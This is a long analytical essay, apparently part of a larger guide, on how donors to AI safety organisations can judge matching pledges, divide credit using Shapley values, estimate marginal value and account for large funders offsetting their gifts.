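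Outside donations are useful evidence of an organisation's quality only if the donors judged it independently. Many donors treat an SFF pledge as a sign that an organisation is good. If they give because SFF approved it, and SFF pays because they gave, neither learns much from the other's decision. Donations from people who had never heard of the pledge would be better evidence of the organisation's quality, even though the pledge did not cause them.

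SFF also wants its grantees to have a broader funding base and more independence. An organisation with 50 regular donors is less vulnerable if Tallinn changes his priorities or a new set of evaluators thinks less of its work. That benefit could justify a match that raised no extra money in its first year, as long as some of the new donors kept giving. The experiments give mixed evidence on whether new donors keep giving.

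A third reason is to make SFF predictable to other donors. With a published ratio, cap and deadline, they know what SFF will do if they give. Without a pledge, they might hold back in the hope that SFF would cover the whole budget. Lightcone Commons describes this as a general problem, since every non-profit funder would prefer to give last and have more left for the things only it cares about. Its remedy is to have funders who want the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. This doesn't put the organisation's money at risk, but it works only for funders who join the programme, while a pledge can reach anyone with $50 to give.

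A matching pledge can also limit how much Tallinn loses if he has misjudged an organisation. If few people give, he keeps the unmatched money and can use it elsewhere. That saves him money if they had good reason not to give, but it also means a good organisation can miss out because it is poor at fundraising.

### What pledges cost

Once an ordinary grant has passed SFF's checks, the recipient has no further work to do. To collect a pledge, the recipient must run a fundraising campaign and submit copies of donor acknowledgements with each quarter's claim. Much of this work is the same for a small pledge as for a large one. If a campaign takes 150 hours of staff time worth $100 an hour, it costs $15,000. That is a minor expense for MIRI, but it would use up most of the $20,000 pledged to the Topos Institute, the smallest pledge of 2025, unless Topos had been planning to raise money anyway.

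Matching pledges also take a long time to pay out. Applications for the main round of 2026 closed on 22 April, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to announce recommendations in September and pay ordinary grants by the end of the year. A recipient that chose the latest matching deadline could still be raising donations in September 2027 and would get its last matching payment after that, at least 17 months after it applied. Until then, it cannot safely rely on the money to hire someone, and the funder has to keep the money available. SFF advises organisations that need funding sooner to seek a speculation grant, which most receive within a month of approval.

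Pledges probably also favour organisations with popular appeal or wealthy supporters. Suppose the evaluators rate two groups equally, and each has the curve used above. One has wealthy supporters and can expect to fill a 1:1 pledge, while the other works on something obscure and can expect to fill half. The first gets a multiplier of 1.71 and the second 1.00. SFF would recommend more for the first group, which then also receives the donations. The first group could deserve both advantages if donors were good judges of the work. The advantages are harder to defend if the second group's research is confidential, highly technical, or unwelcome to donors who work at AI companies.

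A matching pledge is also hard for an applicant to refuse. Only about a third of recipients had one in 2025, so asking for one helped an applicant stand out. If every applicant asked and all had the same multiplier, SFF would raise every curve by the same proportion. With a fixed budget, it would recommend the same amount for each applicant as if nobody had asked, but the money would depend on a fundraiser.

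## How to divide credit between a donor and a matching funder

SFF's leverage multiplier credits a pledge with the outside donations it attracts, and donors to the same fundraiser credit their gifts with the money SFF adds. Suppose a donor gives $1 to a research institute and a matching funder adds $1, and neither would have given without the other. If each claims to have moved $2, their claims total $4, although the institute received only $2.

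Each claim is true by itself. Without her gift the institute would have had nothing, so her counterfactual effect is $2, and so is his. But adding the two figures is a mistake, and *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains why. Her effect is measured against a world where she didn't give and he responded to that, while their joint effect, also $2, is measured against a world where neither gave. The separate effects therefore don't have to add up to the joint one.

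The double counting gets worse with more people. In a blog post on leverage, GiveWell imagined a charity asking 50 million donors for $1 each, on condition that all the others gave too. Each donor could claim to have moved $50 million, so together they would claim $2.5 quadrillion.

Donors' individual effects can also add up to less than their combined effect. Almost no single gift to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in matching money, but SFF would have paid nothing if nobody had given.

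### The Shapley value

The Shapley value divides a total among the parties who produced it. Each party's share is the average amount it adds to the total when it joins, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time.

Suppose a donor will give $1 regardless, and a matching funder will give $1 only if she does. They can join in either order. If she joins first, she adds $1 and he then adds $1. If he joins first, he adds nothing and she then adds $2. Averaged over the two orders, she adds $1.50 and he adds $0.50.

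| | Donor's counterfactual effect | Funder's counterfactual effect | Donor's Shapley value | Funder's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives without the other | $2 | $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Both give regardless | $1 | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Donor gives regardless, funder only if she does | $2 | $1 | $1.50 | $0.50 |

The Shapley values add up to $2 in every row. The counterfactual effects do so only when neither party influences the other.

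Most real matches fall between these cases. Let *g* be the chance that she would give without the match and *r* the chance that he would pay without her gift. Her Shapley value is then

1 + (*g* − *r*)/2,

and his is the rest of the $2. In Karlan and List's experiment, about 87% of the money given under the 1:1 match would have come anyway. If the funder would really have withheld his money, that gives the donor about $1.43 and the funder $0.57.

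The division of credit also depends on what the funder would otherwise do with the money. In *Shapley values*, Nuño Sempere (2019) gives an example in which the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets and the Gates Foundation adds $400,000 in response. Gates would otherwise have spent that money on something half as good. Measured in dollars' worth of bed nets, the Against Malaria Foundation's counterfactual effect is $1.2 million and Gates's is $400,000, which together exceed the $1.4 million total by $200,000. Their Shapley values are $1.1 million and $300,000. If Gates's alternative had been as good as bed nets, the Against Malaria Foundation would have got no credit for attracting the money.

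The same method works for a whole fundraiser. Suppose MIRI's donors would all have given their $1,802,437 without a match, and SFF would have paid its $1,607,000 only in response. The method places SFF and the donors in a random order. A donor's dollar brings in a matching dollar if SFF is ahead of her and the donors ahead of her have not used up the match. If a fraction *x* of the donations come before hers, the chance that SFF also comes before her is *x*, and the match runs out when *x* reaches 0.89. Averaged over all positions, her chance of bringing in a matching dollar is 0.89²/2, or about 40%. Each donated dollar therefore gets about $1.40 of credit, and SFF gets about 55 cents for each dollar it paid. That seems a fair account of what the donors did together. But if one donor credited with $140 had kept her $100, MIRI would have lost only $100, because the other donations would still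 have drawn the full match.

### The argument from waste

Sempere recommends using the Shapley value to make decisions as well as to share credit, because people who each maximise their own counterfactual effect can do less good in total. Suppose a donor and a matching funder can jointly pay for a project that does 2 units of good but fails unless both contribute. Each could instead do 1.5 units of good alone. Each reasons that the project would fail without them, so joining has a counterfactual effect of 2 units, which is more than 1.5. They both join and do 2 units of good, when separately they would have done 3. If they had compared Shapley values, each would have seen a credit of 1 for joining and 1.5 for working alone, and both would have worked alone.

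In Sempere's larger version, 20 people can either all join a project worth 100 that needs every one of them, or each do something separate worth 10. If each person counts the full 100 as their own effect, they will all join, and the group will achieve 100 instead of 200.

Defenders of counterfactual reasoning reply that these people have left out what the funder would do if the donor declined to join. He would do 1.5 of good on his own, and so would she. She should therefore compare the 2 from joining with the 3 from working separately, and decline. *Counterfactual credit assignment* makes the same correction in an example where a joint project helps 3 chickens and each person could help 2 alone. If your partner will follow your lead, joining helps 3 chickens but loses the 2 he would have helped, so your net effect is 1, and you would do better to help 2 alone.

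The correction applies to matching funders too. In a comment on *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, one reader pointed out that a funder whose match draws donors from better charities to a worse one should count that loss as part of the funder's own effect. Rohin Shah, whom Sempere credits with the two-person version of his example, accepted that a perfect calculation would include the loss, but said the calculations organisations publish do not. SFF's outline of its multiplier partly supports him, since it does not deduct donations drawn away from other groups.

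So the waste argument shows that people often calculate counterfactual effects badly, but not that a complete calculation would lead one person to the wrong choice.

### When nobody has committed

To complete the calculation, the donor has to forecast what the matching funder will do, and the funder may be trying to forecast what the donor will do. The table gives the total good done in each case, assuming that a dollar put into the joint project is wasted if the other party doesn't contribute to it.

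| | Funder joins | Funder works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Donor joins | 2 | 1.5 |
| Donor works alone | 1.5 | 3 |

If she expects him to join whatever she does, she should join too, because 2 is better than 1.5. If she expects him to work alone, she should also work alone. Joining is the better choice when she thinks the chance that he will join is above 75%. If two people are each 80% sure that the other will join, it is reasonable for both to join, and both will have predicted correctly. But they will produce 2, when both working alone is also a stable outcome and would produce 3.

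Comparing Shapley values avoids this because neither party has to forecast what the other will do. But it can lead to a bad decision when the other party has already committed. If he has paid his dollar into the project and can't get it back, she can produce 2 by joining or 1.5 by working alone, yet a simple comparison of Shapley values favours working alone. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes this point with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Four people are needed to save 100 lives, and each could instead save 50 alone. If the other three will join regardless, the fourth should join and save 100, even though an equal share of the credit is only 25.

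Matching offers can create either situation. Under an ordinary match, the funder keeps an unclaimed dollar and can spend it on his alternative, so the donor should compare 2 with 3. Under the smart contract, unclaimed money is destroyed, so the funder's alternative is worth nothing and the donor should compare 2 with 1.5.

A natural way to resolve the conflict between Shapley values and counterfactual effects is to calculate Shapley values only for people whose decisions are still open, and treat everyone else's as fixed. When only one person has yet to decide, the two are equal. David Manheim agrees in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* (2023) that Shapley values are for open decisions, but thinks large funders' decisions are nearly always open. Even if a funder decides last this year, the others will adjust to its decision next year.

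Toby Crisford, a reader of Manheim's post, replied that Shapley values can cause waste even then. Suppose three teams could each try to develop a vaccine. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50% chance of success, and a vaccine is worth 8 in total, however many teams succeed.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

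One or two teams would be best. But when all three are deciding, each has a Shapley value of a third after costs, so all three go ahead. A team that knew the other two were going ahead would stay out, because it would add only 1 of benefit at a cost of 2. This undermines Sempere's claim that people who individually maximise Shapley value per dollar will also maximise the total.

Crisford proposed that people with the same goals should talk to each other and agree who does what. Another reader, Michael St. Jules, argued that Shapley values are only for assigning credit and that funders should instead predict one another better. Manheim conceded that he had picked the wrong tool, but objected that the advice to "model counterfactuals better" amounts to telling people to get the right answer and leaves the problem of cooperation unsolved.

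For most donors to a match, that problem is small. The funder has already published the terms, so a donor can take them as given and estimate what her gift will change. If she knows that others will fill MIRI's match, her dollar is worth $1 to MIRI, and the $1.40 of Shapley credit should not make her choose MIRI over a group that can do 1.2 times as much good with the dollar. The problem is more serious for the funder, who chooses before the donors do, and for two large funders who are each waiting to see what the other will pay, though they can often just ask each other.

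### Reporting and rewards

If a matching funder and 350 donors each publish their counterfactual effect, a reader can't add the figures to learn what the group achieved. Shapley values do add up to the group's total, but they depend on who counts as a party. If neither the donor nor the funder would give without the other, each gets credit for $1 of the $2 given. If the research institute also counts as a party, because there would be nothing to fund without it, each of the three gets 67 cents. Adding an equally necessary fundraising platform reduces each share to 50 cents, so the donor's credit has halved even though the donation is the same.

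Sempere acknowledges this and adds that an organisation that switches to Shapley values will look less cost-effective than rivals that still report counterfactual effects. If four parties are all necessary to save a life, a donation from one of them counts as saving one life by the counterfactual method but a quarter of a life by Shapley values.

Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, accept that the Shapley value could in principle handle aid projects whose benefits come in jumps, but say that nobody working in aid has nearly enough information to use it. Calculating it for a matching offer takes fewer guesses than for most aid projects, though *g* and *r* are still guesses.

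A donor and a matching funder may only need to agree on a rule for dividing credit. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities, tells its partners how much credit to claim for a new pledge. Under its 2025 guidance, the organisations whose work caused the pledge claim $10,000 for it, and Giving What We Can claims another $5,000 for keeping in touch with the person afterwards. This prevents double counting without anyone working out what would have happened with every possible combination of contributors.

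If praise and other rewards depend on credit, the method of dividing it affects how funders behave. Suppose a donor will give $1 whether or not it is matched. A matching funder's counterfactual effect is $1 whether he gives outright or only if she does, so he loses no credit by adding the condition. His Shapley value, however, falls from $1 to 50 cents if he adds it. Rewarding funders by Shapley value would therefore discourage the conditional giving that GiveWell worried about.

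That works only if the calculation starts after the funder announces the match. If it starts before, and he would have given the money outright had matching been impossible, his *r* is 1 and he keeps credit for the full $1. Both starting points are defensible. The later one describes what donors can still affect, and the earlier one describes what the funder was willing to do for the charity.

### Who chose where the money went

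The donor who claims to have moved $2 has gained some influence over the funder's dollar. But if the funder is right that his match moved her dollar, his choice of charity also helped decide where her money went. GiveWell objected to influence matching for this reason, and extended the objection to claims of leverage in general.

How much control a donor gives up depends on what she would have done without the match. If she would have given to the institute anyway, she gives up none and directs an extra dollar of the funder's money. If she would have spent the dollar on herself, the funder has influenced her, but she may be glad of it if they both prefer that the institute get $2. The objection is strongest if she would otherwise have given to a charity she thinks is better.

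The funder also gives up some control, since donors decide how much of his money the institute gets. SFF makes matching pledges partly for this reason.

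## When one more dollar helps an organisation most

The good a gift does depends on how the organisation uses the money, however the donor and a matching funder divide the credit. If no other funder changes its plans because of the gift, what matters is the organisation's marginal value, *v*. Donors often approach this by asking whether an organisation has room for more funding, meaning that it could make good use of more money than it expects to receive.

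*Room for more funding*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that what counts as using money well is partly a matter of definition. If an organisation's next $100,000 would do half as much good as its last, one donor may think it has plenty of room for more funding and another may think it has none. Many organisations publish a funding gap, as MIRI did with its $6 million target. Taken literally, a gap implies that every dollar below the target is equally useful and every dollar above it is useless. The article mentions the criticism that a curve showing impact at each level of funding is more accurate.

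The curve usually slopes down because a sensible organisation pays for its best projects first. GiveWell (2021) imagines the Against Malaria Foundation choosing where to hand out bed nets in Nigeria. The first $1 million would go to the areas with the most malaria and save a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million would go to areas with less malaria and save a life for every $8,000. If other donors will give the first $1 million anyway, a new donor saves a life for every $8,000, even if they give early in the year.

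An extra dollar also helps less when an organisation is short of something other than money. GiveWell argued that the surgery charity Smile Train had enough funds for its main programme but too few skilled surgeons. AI safety organisations may be short of people who can supervise others. Suppose a research group has two senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors. If it spends a donation on a ninth junior, that person will work mostly alone unless the group also funds a third supervisor, who could take on four juniors.

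Coefficient Giving concluded in early 2025 that technical safety research no longer lacked useful directions, and that the main shortages were funding and talent. It increased its giving in that area from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The field found uses for the money, but we can't tell from these totals how useful the last grants were compared with the first.

### Hires, reserves and deadlines

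Marginal value can also rise as an organisation grows. Melanie Basnak, a grantmaker, gives the example of a group that goes from two staff to four. One of the new people might advise very rich donors, whom the group could not reach before, so that salary may achieve more than earlier spending did. She adds that small organisations don't always pay for the most valuable things first. They often spend too little on marketing or on their capacity to grow, because this is harder to justify.

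A salary is a large single expense, so the value of a small gift depends on the final total. Suppose an institute wants to hire a researcher for a year at a cost of $200,000. It has raised $150,000 and will not make an offer until it has the rest. The researcher's work would do 400 units of good. If the institute can't hire, it will spend whatever it has on freelance work that does 0.5 units of good per $1,000. It will spend anything it raises above $200,000 the same way.

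With $200,000, freelance work would do 100 units of good and the researcher would do 400, so reaching the total adds 300. Let *P* be the chance that other donors leave the institute short by $10,000 or less. A gift of $10,000 is then worth

5 + 300 × *P* units.

A $50,000 gift can close the whole gap alone, so it is worth 25 units plus 300 times the chance that the other donors would have fallen short by any amount.

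| Chance that others fill the gap | Chance that they miss by $10,000 or less | $10,000 gift, units per $1,000 | $50,000 gift, units per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 10% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 1.1 | 5.9 |

A $10,000 gift will most likely pay for freelance work whether others will probably fill the gap or probably won't, so both kinds of gap are equally unpromising for a donor with that amount. Someone with $50,000 should look for a gap that nobody else will fill. Five people with $10,000 each can do the same if they agree to give together, and the institute can help them by publishing its running total and offering refunds if it can't hire.

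The jump is smaller if the institute would hire someone for nine months with $150,000, or borrow the last $50,000 from its reserves. Thresholds therefore matter most to small organisations with little in the bank. These thresholds can be quite low. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, tried to raise $10,000 for software to help supporters call their representatives. With $6,375 raised, it could not pay for the software from that appeal alone.

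Runway, the number of months an organisation can keep going on the money it has, also creates a threshold. Suppose a group of three spends $30,000 a month and has $240,000, which is eight months of runway. It wants to hire a fourth person for $10,000 a month, but its board requires a year's spending at the new rate before anyone signs a contract. That is $480,000, so the group must raise another $240,000 to hire someone who costs $120,000 a year. Much of the new money will then sit in the bank, and a donor looking at the accounts might think the group didn't need it.

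Money can be worth almost nothing to an organisation if it arrives after a deadline. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), a post by someone who works on AI safety communications and policy, reports that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. A group that hoped to influence the US elections of November 2026 would have had to apply by early May to be sure of an answer before the vote, and earlier if it needed to hire. In September, a donor who could pay within a week could help that group when a much larger but slower funder could not.

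An organisation is therefore likely to gain most from another dollar if it has good candidates it can't afford to hire, if the largest funder won't fund its work for reasons unrelated to quality, if it has just lost income it was counting on, or if it is too small or new for large funders to examine. Real cases fit these descriptions only roughly.

### Good candidates and no money to hire them

Forethought studies how to manage the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. It raised money in late 2025 while still assessing applicants for research posts. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought described a strong pool of candidates and warned that a lack of money might force it to hire fewer than it thought best. It expected to hire at least three researchers.

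| | Baseline | Expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Budget for 2026 | $4.1M | $5.1M |
| Full-time-equivalent staff | 12.9 | 16.0 |
| Money sought, to last until June 2027 | $2.4M | $3.9M |

The expansion budget adds about three people for $1 million, or roughly $324,000 each, compared with about $317,000 per person in the baseline budget. Both figures include other costs, such as events. Since additional staff would cost about as much as existing staff, the marginal value of the money depends on how good the new hires would be. Normally the sixth-best candidate is noticeably worse than the third. A strong candidate pool makes that drop smaller, so the marginal value falls more slowly, but it doesn't by itself make the next dollar more valuable than the last.

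It is also unclear which dollars would have paid for the hires. Forethought already had enough to run its baseline budget until mid-December 2026. The first $2.4 million would have funded the baseline team for about six more months, and only the remaining $1.5 million was for growth. If Forethought wouldn't hire without a longer runway, then money for the baseline also helped it hire. If it would have hired anyway and raised the rest later, a gift in December 2025 mainly reduced the amount it had to raise in 2026.

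A donor should also ask why an organisation with good candidates has no money to hire them. Forethought's explanation was that Coefficient and Longview had both evaluated it and were recommending it to donors, but Coefficient had confirmed that Forethought did not fit the specific preferences of Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money. Some informed donors did give to Forethought, including five of Manifund's regrantors, who each have a budget to award on their own judgement. According to Manifund, the five gave $365,000 in 2025, which would pay for about one person for a year at the rate in Forethought's budget.

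### Work that the largest funder leaves out

In 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving through Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). By default, it would not enter new areas in the near term. For example, it would not fund research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally.

Other kinds of AI safety work were short of Open Philanthropy's money for different reasons. Foundations can't pay for political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States did not want to seem under American influence. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff to assess technical research, and it judged most work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason, to be below its standard. These reasons should affect donors differently, because giving to agent foundations requires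 believing that Open Philanthropy misjudged it, which isn't necessary for giving to a political campaign.

One evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round guessed that organisations in the neglected categories had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. The evaluator estimated that these organisations had to do 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as others to get funded. If so, a donor who funded one that just missed this higher bar could do up to three times as much good as a donor who backed the best rejected project elsewhere. This was one person's estimate from one round, and it assumes that evaluators can compare very different kinds of work on a single scale.

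Several of these gaps had narrowed by November 2026. Good Ventures had reopened to funding work on digital minds in October 2025, and was willing to consider more right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. According to Manifund, Macroscopic now funds AI welfare, and Astralis funds governance work in Europe and Asia from a pool that no single donor dominates. SFF's Freedom Track, which had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million for 2026, recommended $31.22 million. A donor relying on the 2024 list today would overestimate some of the gaps.

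Lobbying may be the largest remaining funding gap. Most AI safety groups in the United States are 501(c)(3) charities, which can do only limited lobbying but whose donors can deduct their gifts from tax. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that large funders are unlikely to give much to 501(c)(4)s. It also says that each donor can give at most $7,000 directly to a political campaign, so a billionaire can give no more than a well-paid engineer. However, the author advocates this sort of giving and is less confident about the size of the effects and what existing funders are doing.

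The source of a donation can matter as much as its size. According to the same post, METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because an organisation that evaluates AI companies' models has to stay independent of them. A donor with no connection to those companies can replace money METR has to refuse.

### A sudden loss of income

In late 2024 PauseAI US (2024) told donors that it had received less funding than expected and would run out of money at the end of the year. It had three full-time staff and wanted $150,000 to continue until the middle of 2025. It planned to spend $260,000 a year on salaries, about $24,000 on running costs and up to $15,000 on events, for a total of nearly $25,000 a month.

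PauseAI US raised $100,000, enough to run for about four months. Its public ledger shows that $90,000 of this came from one donor, so everyone else's gifts paid for less than two weeks. The large gift probably had a high marginal value if the group would otherwise have closed. In that case, it paid for a few months of work and also preserved things that a successor would have had to rebuild, such as a network of volunteers and a lobbyist's contacts. The gift achieved less if the staff would have worked unpaid for a while, or if another donor would have rescued the group.

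Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, argued in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that the group had needed small early donations to keep it running before it could compete for large grants. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, listed a $200,000 grant to the group for raising public awareness and engaging communities (Future of Life Institute, *PauseAI US*, 2026). That would cover about eight months of the group's spending at its 2025 rate. This history fits Elmore's argument, but it is one case, and the group might have survived without the $90,000.

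The appeal did not explain why the money had fallen short. A donor would want to know whether a funder had run out of cash, which reveals nothing about the group's quality, or had looked closely at the group and declined, which may reveal a lot. The reason is clearer when a funder leaves a whole field. A representative of the research organisation Rethink Priorities wrote in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* that its work on wild animals and farmed invertebrates had lost its main backer in this way. The representative thought the organisation had also lost significant funding for research on digital sentience, but called that estimate speculative.

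### Projects too small or too new to examine

In 2019 Coefficient Giving awarded $250,000 to students who wanted to run a summer programme, as a side project, to prepare software engineers for AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it had no permanent full-time staff. The programme became MATS, which now trains cohorts of around 100 people and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full time in AI safety and security.

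Coefficient chose this example to show how early grants can grow in importance, so it is weak evidence about the typical early grant. It also shows that a very large funder can make a small grant, though a shortage of grantmakers usually prevents this. Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct $30 million in the first year, or about $15,000 per working hour. At that rate, ten hours spent on a $50,000 application could instead have been used to direct $150,000. A friend or former colleague of the applicant may already know most of what a grantmaker would learn in those ten hours.

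Small applicants have more options than they did in 2024. Manifund reports that BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, and about four weeks for grants of up to $200,000 to new projects. Around 40 people can approve SFF's speculation grants, and together they control about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began.

There is still some evidence of unmet demand. In 2026 grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, offered $1 million and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money ran out after 33 grants averaging about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round, and funding them at the same average would have taken roughly $1.8 million. Some may have found money elsewhere, and an endorsement from a busy reviewer doesn't prove that a project was good.

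### How to read a funding request

A donor who gives $1,000 needs to know what difference an extra $1,000 would make to the organisation's work, but a fundraising page usually explains what the organisation will do if it reaches its target. GiveWell says it has almost never met a charity that claimed to have enough money, so a target is weak evidence that an organisation needs more.

The base budget pays for the current programme and the expansion budget pays for growth. AI Safety Camp, for instance, asked for $126,000 to run its twelfth edition and $54,000 more to plan further ahead and try to hire another organiser. If it expects to raise $100,000, another $1,000 helps to run the camp. If it expects $150,000, the camp will happen anyway and the $1,000 contributes to a post that it may not be able to fill.

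Reserves are easier to interpret in months than in dollars. For PauseAI US in late 2024, a $10,000 gift paid for twelve days of work in the new year. For an organisation with two years of reserves, the same gift may change nothing until the third year, when its needs and the field's could be very different.

Few requests explain what the organisation will cut if it misses the target, but sometimes the budget makes it fairly obvious. Salaries were almost 90% of PauseAI US's planned spending, so it could not have saved $50,000 over six months without losing staff or paying them less. When most of a budget is for events, travel or grants to others, a shortfall may do less damage, because the organisation can drop the least useful items first.

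Restricting a gift to one project may not increase that project's budget. If a donor gives an institute $50,000 for a particular researcher, the institute can move $50,000 of its unrestricted money from that researcher to other spending. The accounts will then show that the gift paid the researcher's salary, although its effect was to increase the other spending.

GiveWell's scenario analysis is a better method. GiveWell asks a charity what it would do at several levels of total unrestricted funding, and later compares the answers with what the charity did. In late 2009 the health charity VillageReach could use several million dollars over six years. By early 2011 donors had met its short-term need, and it could use only about $1.4 million more over the next several years. A donor can apply the same test to Forethought by checking how much it raised and whether it finishes 2026 with about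 13 staff or about 16.

### How good the estimates are

Even careful estimates of marginal value are rough. GiveWell rounds its cost per life saved up to the nearest $500 because its models are too imprecise to show smaller differences. It also usually estimates the value of a whole funding opportunity, such as one programme in one country, rather than of each dollar. In 2020 it made two grants to the same charity for the same malaria medicine, and expected to save a life for about $2,000 in Burkina Faso and about $8,000 in Chad.

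GiveWell can at least count bed nets and compare death rates. AI safety groups usually count papers, meetings with officials or people trained, and nobody knows how much any of these reduces the chance of a disaster. MATS reports that over 80% of its former fellows work in AI safety, but some of them would have entered the field without the programme.

SFF's evaluators produce the closest thing AI safety has to published estimates, but their curves only rank applicants against each other and don't measure how much good a dollar to any of them would do. The 2024 evaluator who guessed at the higher funding bar also warned that SFF's list of where more money would have gone after that round was not very reliable, because the evaluators had thought less about money beyond their budget, which is the money an outside donor would add. If one malaria programme can vary fourfold between two countries,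 an AI safety group that scores 1.5 times as high as another on such a list may not be the better place to give.

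## How other funders' decisions change the value of a donation

A donor can estimate an organisation's marginal value well and still misjudge a gift, because other funders may change their own grants in response. Suppose someone gives $1,000 to a research institute that has a large regular backer. The backer has made no matching offer, but it sees that the institute now needs less and cuts its next grant by $600. The institute ends up $400 better off, and the backer has $600 more to spend elsewhere.

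The offset, φ, is the share of a donation that another funder cancels in this way, which is 0.6 here. If the institute's next dollar does *v* of good and the large funder's own last dollar does *w*, a donated dollar is worth

(1 − φ)·*v* + φ·*w*.

(In the formulas for matching offers, *w* was the size of the matching funder's cut. Here φ measures the cut, and *w* is the good the freed money does.) With φ at 0.6, *v* at 1 and *w* at 0.5, the dollar is worth 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. Ignoring the offset would give 1, and treating the cancelled money as lost would give 0.4. The table keeps *v* at 1.

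| *w* | φ = 0 | φ = 0.6 | φ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.20 |

Offset doesn't reduce the value of a donation if the donor thinks the large funder's last dollar does as much good as the institute's next one. It matters most to donors who chose the institute because they disagree with the large funder's other choices. It can also change which organisation is the better choice. If a dollar to the institute does 0.7 units of good after offset, a donor would do more good by giving to a smaller group that the large funder would never support and whose next dollar does 0.8.

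### The giver's dilemma

Offset gives donors a reason to hide their plans. Holden Karnofsky described this problem in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014), using the example of two donors who are each willing to fill a charity's whole funding gap. Neither has a reason to give after learning that the other will fill it, so each has a reason to keep quiet and wait for the other to give.

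For example, suppose the gap is $100,000 and both donors think a dollar there does 1 unit of good. Each donor also has a second-choice charity, which they value at 0.8 units per dollar and the other donor values at 0.5. The table shows the good done, in thousands of units.

| | By Alice's estimate | By Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Bob fills the gap, Alice funds her second choice | 180 | 150 |
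| Alice fills the gap, Bob funds his second choice | 150 | 180 |
| Each fills half and gives the rest to a second choice | 165 | 165 |
| Both wait too long and the gap stays open | 130 | 130 |

Karnofsky's ideal is for Alice and Bob to be honest and pay half each. One reader, Michelle Hutchinson, pointed out that the conflict exists only because each trusts their own judgement over the other's. If they agreed on the next-best charity, neither would mind who filled the funding gap, so she suggested that donors with similar values first try to choose that charity together.

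Karnofsky was writing about a real case. In 2014 Good Ventures planned to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more than GiveWell expected from all individual donors combined, so it could easily have cancelled out their choices. Suppose a charity can use $10 million well and individuals give it $2 million. A very large funder could respond in several ways:

| Large funder's policy | It pays | Charity receives | Effect of a further $1,000 gift |
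|---|---|---|---|
| Pay half the gap, announced in advance | $5M | $7M | Charity has $1,000 more |
| Fill the whole gap in advance | $10M | $12M | Charity has $1,000 more than it can use well |
| Give last and fill what is left | $8M | $10M | Large funder saves $1,000 |

A funder that gives last can hit its target exactly, but φ is then 1. Karnofsky thought this would make individuals' choices between charities almost meaningless, because anyone who gave to one charity would in effect be supporting GiveWell's overall allocation. Donors would also have a reason to wait until Good Ventures had given, or to stop reporting their gifts. Good Ventures therefore decided and announced its grants before the December giving season. It still allowed for what GiveWell expected individuals to give, so a gift in one year could slightly lower its grant in the next. Karnofsky considered that link very loose,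 because GiveWell could not predict individual giving well and usually recommended grants in round numbers.

Open Philanthropy discussed the same problem in 2016 with the economist S. Nageeb Ali. According to notes from the conversation, donors might take a couple of years to notice that a large funder was filling whatever funding gaps they left, but could then move to less effective charities.

Good Ventures also used a policy called "splitting", under which it paid only half of what a charity could use and left the rest to others. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether half is the right share and calls it surprising that so few people had studied the question. Ben Hoffman criticised the policy more strongly in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*. He thought splitting treated other donors as opponents who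 would withdraw if Good Ventures paid in full, although they had not done so. He also argued that an even split made little sense between donors of such different sizes.

Whether splitting does more good than filling the whole gap depends on how much others give and what they would otherwise do with the money. Suppose again that the gap is $10 million, and that the large funder's spare money does 0.5 units of good per dollar. If the funder pays half and individuals add $3 million, the charity's $8 million does 8 million units of good and the $5 million the funder keeps does 2.5 million, for a total of 10.5 million. If the funder fills the gap, the charity does 10 million units and individuals use their $3 million elsewhere. Splitting does more good only if that $3 million would do less than about 0.17 units per dollar. If individuals would have filled the other half, splitting does more good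 whenever their money would do less than 0.5 units per dollar elsewhere.

Splitting a funding gap with small donors makes sense if they reliably fill their half and would otherwise give to much weaker charities. Karnofsky feared that many would choose much weaker ones. A critic replied that GiveWell could recommend the next-best charities once its first choices were fully funded. That seems right for donors who follow GiveWell closely, but less so for those attached to one charity.

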